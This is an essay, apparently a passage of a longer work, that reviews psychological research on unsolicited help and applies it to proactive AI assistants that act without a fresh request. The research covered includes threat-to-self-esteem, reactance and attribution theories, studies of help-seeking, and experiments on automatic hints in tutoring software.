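# Unwanted Help: What Psychology Shows and What It Means for AI Assistants

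## What unwanted help is, and why AI assistants raise the question

Unwanted help is help that the recipient would rather not have had. Suppose an analyst preparing a talk leaves one slide half finished overnight, and in the morning she finds that a colleague has rewritten it. He has improved it by shortening the text, making the chart easier to read, and correcting a sales figure she had copied wrongly. But the slide no longer makes the point she was working towards, and she has to decide whether to thank him and whether to change it back.

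Much the same thing could happen with an AI assistant in the colleague's place. OpenAI offers an assistant called a dot, which keeps working between conversations on goals the user has given it. *Getting started with your dot*, an OpenAI help page for new users, suggests having the dot work on a presentation by gathering data and customer feedback, looking into what changed, and updating the deck as new information comes in. An analyst who sets this up on Monday may open her file on Thursday and find a slide she does not recognise.

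### Asked for, wanted, needed

Whether she asked for the change, whether she wanted it, and whether she needed it are separate questions that call for different kinds of evidence, but in everyday talk about unwanted help, people treat them as one question.

What she said or typed shows whether she asked for help. Help that comes without a request is *unsolicited*, even if it turns out to be welcome. Whether she wanted it depends on her preferences, so one has to ask her, and her answer may change over time. She may be annoyed at nine o'clock and grateful at three, when a client questions the sales figure. She needed the help if she would have ended up worse off without it, by standards she cares about herself. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on what would have happened without the help, which both the helper and the recipient judge poorly.

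Almost every combination of these answers occurs. Plenty of unsolicited help is welcome. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, counted herself among the biggest sceptics of AI agents until she set up a dot on her phone. It began to send her notifications about things it had flagged, without further input from her, and these, she wrote, "honestly amazed me". She does not say what they contained or what she would have missed without them, so her account shows that she wanted the help but not whether she needed it. The need is easier to see in *Profoundly Proactive*, where the investor and blogger Siegler (2026) mentions that an assistant reminded him to answer a message by the deadline stated in it.

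Help can also disappoint someone who asked for it. If the analyst asks her colleague to tighten the wording of a slide and gets back a different argument, she would rather have her old slide, even though a record of requests would show that she asked for help.

People sometimes resent help they need. A colleague who points out a woman's wrong sales figure in front of her whole team embarrasses her, though he spares her a worse embarrassment with the client. People can resent help even when they asked for it. A man recovering from a stroke may need his wife to button his shirt, and ask her to, and still hate it. People can also welcome help they don't need, as when a student asks for the solution to an exercise she could have worked out in ten more minutes and is delighted to get it. And some help is not requested, needed or welcome, as when a colleague changes the font on a finished slide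 to one he happens to like.

Unwanted help becomes *imposed* help when the recipient has no real chance to refuse it. The overnight rewrite comes close. The analyst can restore yesterday's version, but that takes more work than saying no beforehand would have.

Standing instructions make it harder to tell whether help was requested. If the analyst told her dot on Monday to keep the deck current, she asked for changes in general but not for Thursday's rewrite in particular. Such cases come up now and then between colleagues, but all the time with an assistant that works from goals. It makes sense to classify each act separately, so a change she did not request is unsolicited even if she gave the assistant general permission to make changes. That permission still matters because it bears on whether she wanted the change and whether she had a chance to refuse it.

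### Kinds of help and their effects

Researchers who study help at work call it *reactive* when it follows a request and *anticipatory* when it comes before any request. An anticipatory helper can either propose the help and wait for a yes (*offering*) or go ahead without waiting (*providing*). For example, a colleague who writes "shall I have a go at slide six?" is offering, while one who rewrites the slide overnight is providing.

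The same distinction applies to software. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, a feature introduced in October 2026 predicts the user's next message and places it in the message box. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), pressing Tab accepts the suggestion without sending it, so the user can still edit it first. This is almost purely an offer, but OpenAI turned the feature on by default, so users receive suggestions without asking until they switch it off. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, Amanda Caswell applies the distinction to household errands, writing that letting an AI find a better deal on her internet bill is very different from letting it sign her up with a new provider.

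Many tasks mix offering help with providing it. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television that the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The dot notices the new price, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. It provides the research but only offers to request the refund. The user can decline that offer, but the message has already interrupted her by the time she reads it.

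Help differs in how much work it leaves to the recipient, as well as in timing. *Direct help* supplies the answer or does the task. A *hint* gives a pointer and leaves the work to the recipient, as when the colleague writes "check the March figure" but doesn't change anything. Psychologists also call direct help dependency-oriented and hints autonomy-oriented.

Help can affect both people's *felt competence*, which is how able they think they are, and their *actual skill*, which is how well they perform without help. One can change without the other. After the rewrite, the analyst may think she is bad at slides, even though her slides are as good as they were last week. Or she may let an assistant build her decks for a year, feel very capable, and struggle when it is unavailable. Questionnaires measure felt competence, but measuring actual skill requires a test without help. Researchers use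 the term *self-threat* for when an event makes people feel that their competence or independence is in question. They expect more of it on an *identity-relevant task*, one that is important to how people see themselves, as coding may be for a programmer.

*Autonomy*, in this psychological sense, is the feeling that one's actions are one's own choice. It differs from independence, which means doing without help. An executive who hands her calendar to a secretary gives up independence but keeps her autonomy, because she chose the arrangement. (Writers on AI also use the word for a machine's ability to act without supervision.) Psychological theories differ on why help sometimes damages felt competence or autonomy.

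### How researchers study help

Much of the evidence comes from *vignette experiments*, in which people read a short description of a situation and report how they would react. For example, one group might read the slide story with a request in it and another group the same story without one, so any difference in their answers comes from the request. The weakness is that people may react differently in a real situation than they imagine.

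In a *diary study*, participants fill in a brief questionnaire about their everyday lives each day for a week or two. The researcher then compares each person's days with help to the same person's days without it, so lasting differences between people, such as a gloomy temperament, don't affect the comparison. Day-to-day changes still can. On a day when everything goes wrong, a participant may both get more help and feel less able, even though the help didn't cause the feeling.

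To establish causes, researchers compare people who get the help with a *control group*, who get no help or a different kind. If people are assigned to the groups at random, the groups will differ on average only in the help they get. This comparison is also the best available way to tell whether people needed the help, since the control group shows what happens without it.

Studies measure their outcomes on different scales, so researchers often convert the gap between two groups into a *standardised difference*, or Cohen's *d*, after the statistician Jacob Cohen:

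*d* = (average of the helped group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their group's average. For example, if people rate their own competence from 1 to 7, the helped group averages 4.6, the control group averages 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1.0, then *d* is −0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the control group rate themselves above the average helped person. Cohen suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but only as a rough guide. A small drop in felt competence that recurs every working day may matter more than a large one that happens once.

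Finally, many studies use an analysis called *mediation* to try to show why help has an effect. A researcher might propose that unrequested help raises self-threat, which makes people less willing to accept help later. The researcher estimates both links and multiplies the estimates. If the help raises self-threat by 0.5 points, and each extra point of self-threat goes with 0.4 points less willingness, then self-threat accounts for a 0.2-point drop in willingness.

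The method is limited at the second link, from self-threat to willingness, because the study assigned help at random but did not assign self-threat. People who arrived in a bad mood may report both more threat and less willingness, which would produce the same statistical result even if the threat had no effect. A mediation result is therefore consistent with a proposed explanation but does not establish it. A stronger test would change the self-threat directly, for instance by reassuring half of the participants about their ability before the help arrives.

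### Proactive assistants in late 2026

At first, chatbots gave help almost only in reply to something the user typed. A *proactive assistant* makes suggestions or acts without a fresh prompt each time. OpenAI moved in this direction in September 2025 with Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that its head of applications, Fidji Simo, presented as help for people who do not think to ask or do not know how. Simo was in effect claiming that people miss out on much of the help they need because they don't ask for it. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) includes her remarks and a caution that not everyone will want a proactive chatbot.

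Dots followed on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* (2026) calls them "always-on agents"; each has its own cloud computer and works in the apps the user connects. At launch, OpenAI offered them mainly to subscribers on its more expensive plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that they needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would show how people used them. On 2 December the company extended them to ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan, and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. In its announcement, OpenAI promised that dots "find ways to help before you ask".

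Siegler reported that Meta's rival, Muse, was still at the top of Apple's App Store in late October, six weeks after its launch. He also named xAI's Grok Bot, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Duet and a start-up called Instinct as competitors. He said these services monitor a user's inbox, calendar and to-do list, work out what to nudge the user about, and sometimes propose actions. He valued the nudges because people often don't make any requests when there is no limit on what they can ask for.

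An assistant's settings determine how much it may do before the user agrees. OpenAI gives its dots more freedom to gather information than to act. Between conversations, they can review connected apps and run scheduled checks, unprompted research that Southern (2026) describes as read-only in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. Users decide which actions a dot may take alone, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes personal "Custom Rules" and a separate check before a dot acts. Purchases require the user's explicit consent after a review of the merchant, items, total and card, according to OpenAI's *Nota Keluaran* (2026), a running list of product releases. Since December, an activity view has also shown background work, which the user can stop or redirect. Since late October, some American subscribers have been able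 to separately turn on texting, which lets the dot send them unprompted updates it rates as relevant.

Grok Bot leans further towards providing help. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, an automatic review checks each action, and most actions then go ahead without the user's approval. When an action needs consent, the user sees an approval card and can allow the action once or always. Any action that matches a user's "Ask first" rule always produces a card. Some cards include sensible warnings, for example that an action is irreversible, changes security settings or shares data outside the chat. Rewriting a slide in the analyst's own file does none of these things, so unless she had written a rule about her slides, she might well find the work already done.

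A colleague has his own job to do and only occasionally rewrites other people's slides, but an assistant with access to someone's mail, calendar and files can find something to help with at any hour. OpenAI credits the December expansion to efficiency gains that made dots cheaper to run. A company's default settings also determine how much unrequested help many people receive at once. The market offers some protection, since Siegler expects users to switch off an assistant that is too proactive, though he thought Muse and dots struck the balance well in his early testing. But people switch off only help they notice and dislike, so this would not protect a user who enjoys the suggestions while slowly losing the ability to do the work without them.

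## The view that helpers should wait to be asked

The analyst's colleague could have left slide six alone until she asked him for help. The first argument for making this a general rule is that a helper knows little about the other person's situation. The colleague can see that a chart is cluttered, but not that the analyst wanted every figure on it, meant to finish it in the morning, or already feels out of her depth in the job. She knows these things and takes them into account when she decides whether to ask, so a helper who waits doesn't need to be good at reading people.

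That argument would hold even if unrequested help only wasted the colleague's evening. The psychological argument implies that even good help, such as the corrected sales figure, can hurt the person who gets it. Psychologists have several theories of why. On all of them, the overnight rewrite could harm the analyst, but they differ on how, and so on what the colleague should have done differently.

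### What the rewrite does to the analyst

The most influential explanation is the *threat-to-self-esteem model*, which Jeffrey Fisher, Arie Nadler and Sheryle Whitcher-Alagna published in 1982. *A developmental model of recipients' reactions to aid* (Shell and Eisenberg, 1992) still called it the dominant framework in the field. *Helping may be Harming*, by Gray, Spector and colleagues, summarises the model as saying that helpful acts contain both support and threat, and that people react badly when they find an act mainly threatening. The rewrite supports the analyst because it spares her an error in front of a client and shows that her colleague cares, but it also threatens her because it marks her as someone whose work needed fixing. Park and Maner (2009) hold that an event threatens people only to the extent that they have staked their self-worth on the matter, so the rewrite should not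 bother an analyst who regards slides as a chore.

*Attribution theory* concerns how people explain what happens to them and to others. People tend to pity and help someone whose trouble they attribute to low ability, and to scold someone whose trouble they attribute to laziness. The psychologist Sandra Graham pointed out that a recipient can therefore take help as a sign that the helper thinks she lacks ability. When her colleague steps in, the analyst supposes that he would have waited if he had thought she could fix the slide herself. He has seen a lot of slides, so she concludes that he is probably right about her. *The Unintended Negative Consequences of Help in Childhood* (Sierksma and Shutts, 2025) cites research by Graham and Barker in which even young children took help as a sign of incompetence.

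If help does harm because of what recipients infer about their ability, better information should prevent the harm. *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations* (Nadler, 2002) reviews experiments on affirmative action that bear on this. Women who learned that they had been given a leadership role because of their gender rated their leadership abilities lower than women who had won the role on merit, and in one study they chose a less demanding task. When the experimenters also gave them positive information about their qualifications, they no longer chose the easier task. They had still received the role because of their gender, but they had less reason to infer that they lacked ability.

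Jack Brehm's 1966 *reactance theory* holds that when people believe they are free to do something and that freedom is threatened, they want to regain it, especially if it matters to them. The theory does not involve ability. The analyst was free to decide what slide six would argue, so she may restore yesterday's version, including the parts she would admit were worse, even if she is certain that she makes the best slides in the firm.

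*The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) sets out *self-determination theory*, which holds that everyone has innate needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (feeling connected to others). People can rely on others and keep their autonomy, so the theory doesn't imply that help is bad in itself. The rewrite is a problem because the analyst no longer experiences the slide as her own doing. Deci and Ryan report that positive feedback makes people more interested in an activity for its own sake only when they feel responsible for having done it well. If her manager compliments slide six on Friday, the praise won't make her more interested in the work, because she doesn't feel responsible for the slide.

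The last explanation rests on the norm that people should return favours. Martin Greenberg, who developed the theory of *indebtedness*, expressed the felt obligation as a weighted sum:

*I* = *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*C*

*B* is the recipient's benefit and *C* is what the helper gave up, both as the recipient sees them, and the weights *w* are how much each counts for her. Suppose the colleague gave up his whole evening but the analyst has no use for the result. *B* is zero, but she still owes him something for *C*, and she never agreed to the debt. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Feeling Gratitude and Depletion*, argue that until people can repay a favour, they use self-control to manage the urge to repay it, which tires them.

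### What would take the harm away

These explanations are easiest to tell apart by changing the story. Suppose the colleague rewrites one slide for everybody on the team. Or he proposes the change first, and the analyst can refuse without any awkwardness. Or she can soon do him a similar favour. Or she owes him nothing in the first place, because he is an editor whose salary covers the work. The theories then make different predictions about the harm:

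| Theory | He does it for everyone | She can easily refuse | She can repay him | She owes him nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Disappears | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Reactance | Remains | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Self-determination | Remains | Shrinks | Remains | Remains |
| Indebtedness | Remains | Disappears if she refuses | Disappears | Disappears |
| Threat to self-esteem | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |

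According to attribution theory, help does less harm when everyone gets it, because she can't infer much about herself from something that happened to the whole team. Making the help easy to refuse changes little on this theory, since even a polite offer suggests that the colleague thought she needed it. For reactance theory, an easy refusal matters most. It also matters in self-determination theory, but if she accepts and he then does all the work, her need for competence may still go unmet. An AI assistant that edited every analyst's slides overnight would meet the conditions in the first and last columns, since everyone would get the help and nobody would owe it a favour. Attribution and indebtedness theories would then predict little harm, while reactance theory would predict as much as before.

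Self-affirmation theory, which Claude Steele developed in the 1980s, suggests a remedy that isn't in the table. Steele argued that people defend an overall sense of being adequate, and that after a setback in one area they can restore it through another. Reminding the analyst that she is an excellent negotiator might therefore ease her embarrassment about the slide. Attribution theory gives no reason to expect this, because the reminder doesn't change what she concluded about her slides.

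The helper's motive may also matter. Weinstein, DeHaan and Ryan (2010), in *Attributing autonomous versus introjected motivation to helpers and the recipient experience*, had people read about acts of help. Readers felt more gratitude towards helpers who seemed to act freely than towards those who seemed to act under inner pressure. If a man tells his colleague that he only fixed her slide because he would have felt guilty otherwise, she may feel less indebted to him, but she is likely to thank him less warmly.

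### When threatened people try harder

According to the 1982 model, people who feel threatened by help will feel worse, think less of the helper and avoid asking again, but they will also do more for themselves. People who cite the model against unrequested help often forget this last prediction. Threatening help gives people a reason to become self-reliant that comfortable help does not, because the surest way to end the discomfort of depending on others is to stop needing their help.

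Fisher and Nadler had already seen signs of this in *Effect of donor resources on recipient self-esteem and self-help*. Some participants in their experiment received aid from a donor with plenty of resources, while others had an equally rich potential donor but received nothing. Those who got the aid saw themselves less positively and tended to make more effort to help themselves. Aid from a donor with little to spare had the opposite effects. The effect on effort was only a tendency, so it is weak evidence on its own.

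This prediction makes the threat model hard to use in support of the view that helpers should wait. An analyst who resents the rewrite may spend a month learning to make better charts, while one who is delighted with it may leave the next deck to her colleague. How she feels the next morning is therefore a poor guide to how skilled she will be by spring.

Threat does not always lead to effort, though. In 1986 Nadler and Fisher revised the model so that the outcome depends on *perceived control*, the recipient's belief that she can change her situation by her own actions. Under the revised model, an analyst who thinks she can learn to make charts should respond to the rewrite by practising. If she is convinced that she has no eye for design, the same rewrite should make her give up and go on depending on him.

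Self-determination theory makes a similar distinction for different reasons. Deci and Ryan write that people whose needs go unmet may comply, defy or become helpless, and that motivation of any kind requires some sense of competence. So a rewrite that undermines the analyst's autonomy but leaves her confident should make her defiant, and one that destroys her confidence should make her helpless. But Deci and Ryan regard defiance as defensive and expect it to reduce people's vitality and health. They would expect this even if the analyst improved her skill by practising charts until midnight to prove her colleague wrong.

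### Prediction or hindsight?

A critic could object that a model this flexible fits any result. Its defenders could call the rewrite supportive if the analyst is pleased and threatening if she sulks. They could also say that she must have felt in control if she practises, and that she must not have if she gives up.

The early experiments give the critic some support. Fisher and Nadler, in *The Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient on Recipient's Reactions*, found that aid from someone similar lowered recipients' self-esteem and self-confidence, whereas aid from someone dissimilar raised their self-esteem. The natural explanation is that people compare themselves with their equals. Yet recipients in the donor-resources experiment also thought less of themselves after aid from someone better off, and Maryland Today's *When Helping Hurts the Helper* reports research in which unrequested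 offers of help could backfire, especially when they came from a higher-status colleague. The model can therefore attribute the threat to equality when the helper is a peer and to inequality when the helper is better off or has higher status. Either explanation is plausible, but together they leave few cases that could prove the model wrong.

Theorists have also disagreed about which people would suffer most from receiving help. Some predicted it would be those with low self-esteem, who have the least to lose before they feel worthless, while others predicted it would be those with high self-esteem, because needing help conflicts with how they see themselves. The idea that help can threaten self-esteem is compatible with both predictions.

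Two theories can sometimes explain the same result. Brehm and Cole found in 1966 that when it was important to people to be free of obligations, imposing a favour on them made them less willing to help the giver than people who had received no favour. They took this as evidence for reactance. Greenberg and Saxe (1975) report in *Importance of Locus of Help Initiation and Type of Outcome* that John Schopler instead explained it by attribution, arguing that the favour was so far outside normal behaviour that recipients thought it served the giver's needs rather than their own.

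The way a study measures help can also hide the difference. Zhan and colleagues argue that receiving help is tiring because it makes people feel indebted, but one of the three statements in their measure of receiving help is "today, I owe my colleagues favors". The measure already includes debt, so it is unsuitable for showing that help creates debt.

*The Right Support* (Baker, 2025) warns that researchers often blame threatened self-esteem when the help may simply have been bad. The rewritten slide no longer makes the analyst's point, which would be enough to annoy her even if her self-esteem were not threatened.

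Defenders of the threat model can reasonably answer the charge of hindsight. Fisher and Nadler chose their conditions before they saw any results, and they compared people who got aid with people who didn't. Researchers can also measure in advance who should feel threatened. Park and Maner cite studies in which threats to academic competence lowered self-esteem more among people who had based their self-worth on academic success. Park et al. (2023) note that threatened people may either approach a problem or avoid it, and they also urge researchers to assess the conditions that determine which happens. And the model predicts that threatened people will think worse of themselves and also try harder, an unusual combination that neither a bad mood nor a bad slide would obviously produce.

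This answer works for particular predictions, such as the one about perceived control. It works less well for the model as a whole, which has no rule for adding up the supportive and threatening features of a new case. For the rewritten slide, the model is more useful as a list of things to check than as a forecast.

The narrower theories make predictions that are easier to prove wrong, and Greenberg and Saxe tested several of them. They asked 149 students to imagine writing a history paper when a fellow student had already borrowed a key book from the library. In one version the participant asked to borrow the book, in another the fellow student offered it, and in a third he offered it and brought it over even though the participant said it wasn't needed. The book then either saved the participant five hours of work or turned out to be useless. In the useless version, the helper also lost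 five hours and probably a good exam result by lending it.

On a scale from 1 to 10, averaged over both outcomes, students' liking for the helper was about 7.6 after a request, 7.0 when he helped despite their refusal, and 6.4 after an offer. Only the difference between the request and the offer was statistically reliable. If reactance were the main cause, liking should have been lowest when he ignored their refusal. This is only weak evidence against reactance, since an imaginary scenario about a library book hardly threatens anyone's freedom, but it does count against the assumption that ignoring a refusal always makes things worse.

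The results on obligation are a bigger problem for the rule that helpers should wait to be asked. Students felt most obliged to the helper when they had asked for the book, with a rating of about 6.4, compared with 5.3 when he offered it and 5.2 when he imposed it. If help is unpleasant because it leaves people feeling indebted, waiting for a request makes it more unpleasant. A defender can reply that people mind a debt less when they chose to take it on, but that reply relies on the theories about freedom and autonomy.

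Greenberg and Saxe suggested that people infer their own need from their behaviour, so those who have asked for something conclude that they must have needed it. In line with this, students who had asked for the useless book rated its owner as more helpful than did students who had received it without asking.

An earlier experiment by Broll and colleagues, which Greenberg and Saxe discuss, had the opposite result. Participants working on a difficult logic problem liked a consultant less when they had asked for his help than when he had offered it. Greenberg and Saxe proposed that asking an expert for help with logic means admitting to being less able than the expert, whereas asking for a book only means that someone else got to the library first. They proposed this explanation after seeing both results, but it can be tested, for example by having students ask for an explanation of the book's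 argument instead of the book. If they are right, waiting to be asked suits help with things that anyone might lack. It suits identity-relevant tasks much less well, because the analyst would have to tell her colleague that she can't make the chart work.

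## The view that people get too little unrequested help

The analyst would never have asked her colleague to correct the sales figure, because she didn't know she had copied it wrongly. Waiting to be asked works only if the person who needs help notices the problem, knows that somebody could help, and is willing to ask. People who hold this view think these conditions often aren't met, especially for those who need help most.

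### Why people don't ask

The simplest reason people don't ask for help is that they haven't noticed a mistake, but they can also be unaware that there is anything to ask for. Wolz and Kaiser (1988), in *An Automated Consultant for Interactive Environments*, observed that casual users of computer systems tend to keep using only the starter set of commands. A man who files fifty e-mails one at a time every morning doesn't feel he needs help, since he gets through them, and he can't ask about a command he has never heard of.

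Others know that help is available and still don't ask. Landis, Fisher and Menges (2022) write in *How employees react to unsolicited and solicited advice in the Workplace* that employees are often reluctant to seek advice despite its potential benefits. In *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, Roll, Aleven and colleagues studied students learning geometry from a computer program with built-in hints. They inferred from the program's logs that students acted on mistaken beliefs, among them "Only weak people ask for help". The hints came from a program, so the fear of looking weak doesn't seem to depend on the helper being a person.

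Some people have good reasons for not asking for help. *Avoiding Help Avoidance* (Maniktala, Cody and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which novice programmers explained why they had not requested hints. Some doubted that the hints would be useful, and others wanted to be independent. Wanting to be independent is a preference rather than a misjudgement, and a helper who steps in anyway overrides it.

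Teaching people to ask for help would let them decide when to get it. Roll and colleagues tried this with software that commented on how students used hints, for instance when they kept guessing or clicked through hints without reading them. In the first study, the software classified 17 per cent of students' actions as errors of this kind, and students who made more of them learned less (a correlation of −0.42). Students who got the comments used hints better, and in the second study they were still spending longer on hints a month later. But they learned no more geometry than the control group. One explanation Roll and colleagues consider is that students who don't care about geometry both misuse hints and learn little. If so, the correlation is weak evidence of how much students lose by not asking.

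The psychologists Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley study why people hesitate to ask for help, and the research has changed their own behavior in different ways. Epley no longer hesitates to ask, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where he works. Zhao now offers help unprompted because she knows how reluctant others are to ask. On a trip to see some redwoods, for example, she offered to take other visitors' photographs. Unlike Epley's change, which helps only him when he is in need, Zhao's helps people who have never read the research.

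### Spoken advice for novices

Bar-Or and Meyer (2019), in *What Is Good Help?*, compared two policies for giving advice. Novices worked with an unfamiliar e-mail system while experienced users advised them remotely by voice. In the "pull" condition the novice had to request the advice, and in the "push" condition the adviser decided when to give it.

Unrequested advice improved performance more than requested advice, but only on unfamiliar tasks, especially difficult ones. This fits the argument well, because people who have done a similar task before can usually tell what they are missing and ask about it, but a newcomer may not know where to start.

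By the available measures, the novices had needed the unrequested advice. They also recognised that it was helpful, but they were not interested in getting such advice in future.

Users of software rarely ask for help and tend to dislike help they didn't ask for, possibly because software gives it clumsily. Bar-Or and Meyer used human advisers to test this explanation, since a person can hear hesitation, explain a point in other words and stop talking when the novice gets the idea. Novices didn't want more unrequested advice even from people, so clumsy software cannot be the only cause. But the study compared two ways of getting advice from a person, so it doesn't show that advice from people and from machines is equally unwelcome. A human adviser may even make the novice uncomfortable in a way that software doesn't, because he has to watch the novice fumble to know when to speak.

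### Do helpers worry too much?

People often hold back from helping because they fear how the other person will react. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Can I Help?* describes the worry that an offer of help will offend someone by suggesting that she couldn't cope alone. This reasoning is essentially that of attribution theory. James Dungan, David Munguia Gomez and Nicholas Epley investigated whether potential helpers worry too much in four studies, published in 2022 as *Too Reluctant to Reach Out*.

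In the first, 100 adults recruited online thought of people they knew who might be going through a difficult time. The better they expected their support to be received, the more likely they were to express it. If their expectations were too low, some people would therefore miss out on support.

The second study tested whether these expectations were accurate. Each of 120 students wrote a supportive e-mail to someone on campus and predicted how the recipient would react. The researchers then asked the recipients how they had reacted. The writers underestimated how warm and well put their messages would seem, and how good recipients would feel, by standardised differences of 0.36 to 0.66 (Epley et al., 2023). They overestimated how awkward recipients would feel by 0.71. Most of these gaps are close to medium on Cohen's rough scale.

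The third study used 50 pairs of strangers. One member of each pair wrote about a current difficulty, and the other read this account and then did their best to support them in person. The supporters again expected a less positive reaction than they got. However, Manis (2022) notes in *People systematically underestimate how positively recipients will respond to social support* that many people think support from a stranger is inappropriate.

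In the fourth study, 300 adults imagined either giving support or receiving it. Of those who imagined giving it, 76 per cent thought first about competence, such as whether they would find the right words. Only 25 per cent of those who imagined receiving it did so, and the rest thought first about warmth. For example, a man writing to a bereaved friend may keep rewriting a sentence when the friend will mostly notice that he wrote. This difference in focus is an incomplete explanation. If supporters overlook warmth, they should misjudge it most, but Epley et al. report that supporters in this study underestimated the ratings for warmth and competence by similar amounts.

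Other researchers have found the same tendency with smaller gestures. The preregistered experiments in *The surprise of reaching out* (2022) showed that people underestimate how much others appreciate a brief message or a small gift.

None of this shows that unrequested support is better than requested support, since Dungan and his co-authors compared what supporters expected with what recipients felt. An experimenter also told the supporters to write or speak, whereas in ordinary life people hold back some messages for good reason. The messages they hold back may be the ones recipients would like least.

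A kind e-mail also differs from a rewritten slide in that it changes nothing the recipient has made and rarely implies that she has done something badly. An experiment by Amit Kumar and Epley, which Epley et al. describe, suggests how much of the finding should carry over to the slide. People predicted how others would feel about getting a cupcake, either by chance or as an act of kindness. They expected the two groups to be equally pleased, but those who got it as a kindness were more pleased, and the predictors underestimated only that group's reaction. So people seem to judge the value of a cupcake fairly well but underestimate the value of the kindness. The colleague may likewise underrate how much the analyst will appreciate his giving up an evening for her, but the experiment gives him no reason to think he underrates how much she will like the new chart.

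### Automatic hints in teaching software

Teaching software offers a better test of help with a task. *Intelligent tutoring systems*, which follow a student's work step by step and respond to it, can give thousands of hints, record who asked for them, and later test the students without hints.

Designers of tutoring software must decide when to give students information and when to withhold it so that they learn most, a problem Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the *assistance dilemma* in 2007. If the tutor explains a step, the student saves time and frustration, but she may learn it only superficially or stop trying to work things out. If the tutor doesn't explain it, she may discover the step herself, or waste half an hour and give up.

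Leaving the decision to students does not solve the dilemma, because many of them rarely ask. Deep Thought, a tutor at North Carolina State University, teaches students to construct logic proofs and has a hint button. *The Impact of Looking Further Ahead* (2021) reports that in autumn 2017 the tutor's users requested a median of zero hints per problem, although they often had difficulty. Other students ask too readily. In research that Roll and colleagues cite, 30 per cent of students' actions were hint requests made too quickly for them to have read the hints properly.

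Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma*, therefore had Deep Thought predict when a student needed help. They used earlier students' work to classify each step of a proof by how long it took and how much it contributed to a short solution. They treated a single quick but unhelpful step as a reasonable guess, and a second in a row, or a slow unhelpful step, as a sign that the student needed help. When the software predicted that a student would need help, it displayed a statement worth proving next but left the student to work out how to prove it.

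The researchers randomly assigned 123 students to two groups, balanced by their scores on a first test. Both groups could request hints, but one group also received the automatic hints. The 111 students who finished then solved five harder problems without hints. Those who had received automatic hints took 18 minutes on average, compared with 29 minutes for the control group (*d* = 0.8). Their proofs were also more efficient (*d* = 0.4), although that difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Accuracy hardly differed between the groups.

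During training, the students with automatic hints also asked for help less often, an average of 6 times compared with 14 in the control group. When they did ask, they had typically worked on the step for 44 seconds, compared with 21 in the control group. The automatic hints kept arriving throughout training, so they may have made requests unnecessary rather than made the students more self-reliant. The final test had no hint button, so it can't show whether these students would have asked for help once the automatic hints stopped.

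In the control group, the software predicted that students needed help in 2,018 steps where they got no hint. It was wrong in 761 of these, about 38 per cent, because the student managed well without one. So although the software's hints improved learning on average, it would have offered many that students didn't need. Maniktala and colleagues had deliberately set it to risk unnecessary hints rather than miss students in trouble.

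They doubt that automatic hints would help students if given at just any moment. In earlier academic terms, when Deep Thought gave hints at random, students who got more hints tended to take longer on the final test (a correlation of 0.49). This is weaker evidence than the trial, because hints appeared after a roughly fixed share of steps. Students who solved problems in a roundabout way therefore got more hints, and they may have been slower anyway.

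Razzaq and Heffernan got the opposite result in *Hints*. They taught algebra to 72 pupils aged 12 to 14 with a program called ASSISTments, and 61 of them completed both halves of the experiment. Each pupil learned one topic with hints on request and another with a hint after every error. On tests without help, scores rose by 13.7 percentage points with hints on request and by 4.1 with automatic hints, a standardised difference of 0.35. The advantage came from pupils who requested many hints, while the two methods worked about equally well for those who requested few.

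The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Deep Thought added automatic hints to hints on request, whereas ASSISTments replaced hints on request with automatic ones, so pupils lost control over when help came. An error is also a crude sign of need, because a pupil who has merely slipped gets the same hint as one who is lost. The last hint in each ASSISTments sequence gave the answer. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) calls this a bottom-out hint and reserves it for students who are entirely stuck. Razzaq and Heffernan add that their pupils had used hints on request all year and had only one lesson to get used to automatic hints.

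In several studies, weaker students gained the most. Maniktala, Cody and colleagues compared two kinds of automatic hint among 100 users of Deep Thought: a text message that appeared after a minute of inactivity, and an unfinished step placed inside the student's own proof. Students used 93 per cent of the unfinished steps but only 63 per cent of the messages. Among students who started with low scores, those given unfinished steps later took 36 minutes on the final test, compared with 53 for those given messages, and wrote shorter proofs. Students with high initial scores did about equally well with either kind. Because everyone in the trial got automatic hints, it shows that presentation matters but not that automatic hints are better than none.

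The newest trial, *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, October 2026), had 117 adults solve calculus problems on paper under a phone camera, with help from an AI tutor running on GPT-5.6 Sol. For one group, the tutor answered questions without seeing the page. For a second, it could see the page when it answered, and for a third, it could also speak up unasked. All three groups improved, and their scores on a final test without help did not differ detectably. With only 117 people across three groups, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. An exploratory analysis suggested that people who knew little calculus might have gained from unrequested help.

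These learners rated the unrequested help as supportive, and about a third wanted it more often. Kotalwar and colleagues summarise earlier research by Otmani and colleagues, in which learners watching an instructional video felt they had more choice and control when their mentor waited for questions, though how much they learned did not differ significantly. Learners in the later study may have been happier with unrequested help because the tutor responded to errors in their own handwriting, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

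### Better results, but for whom?

Someone who thinks helpers should wait to be asked can accept all these gains and still object that better performance doesn't mean people welcome the help or build skill from it. The novices in Bar-Or and Meyer's study did better but didn't want more advice. A novice who performs well while an expert talks her through a task may also struggle alone the next day, as some school pupils did after having unrestricted access to an AI model.

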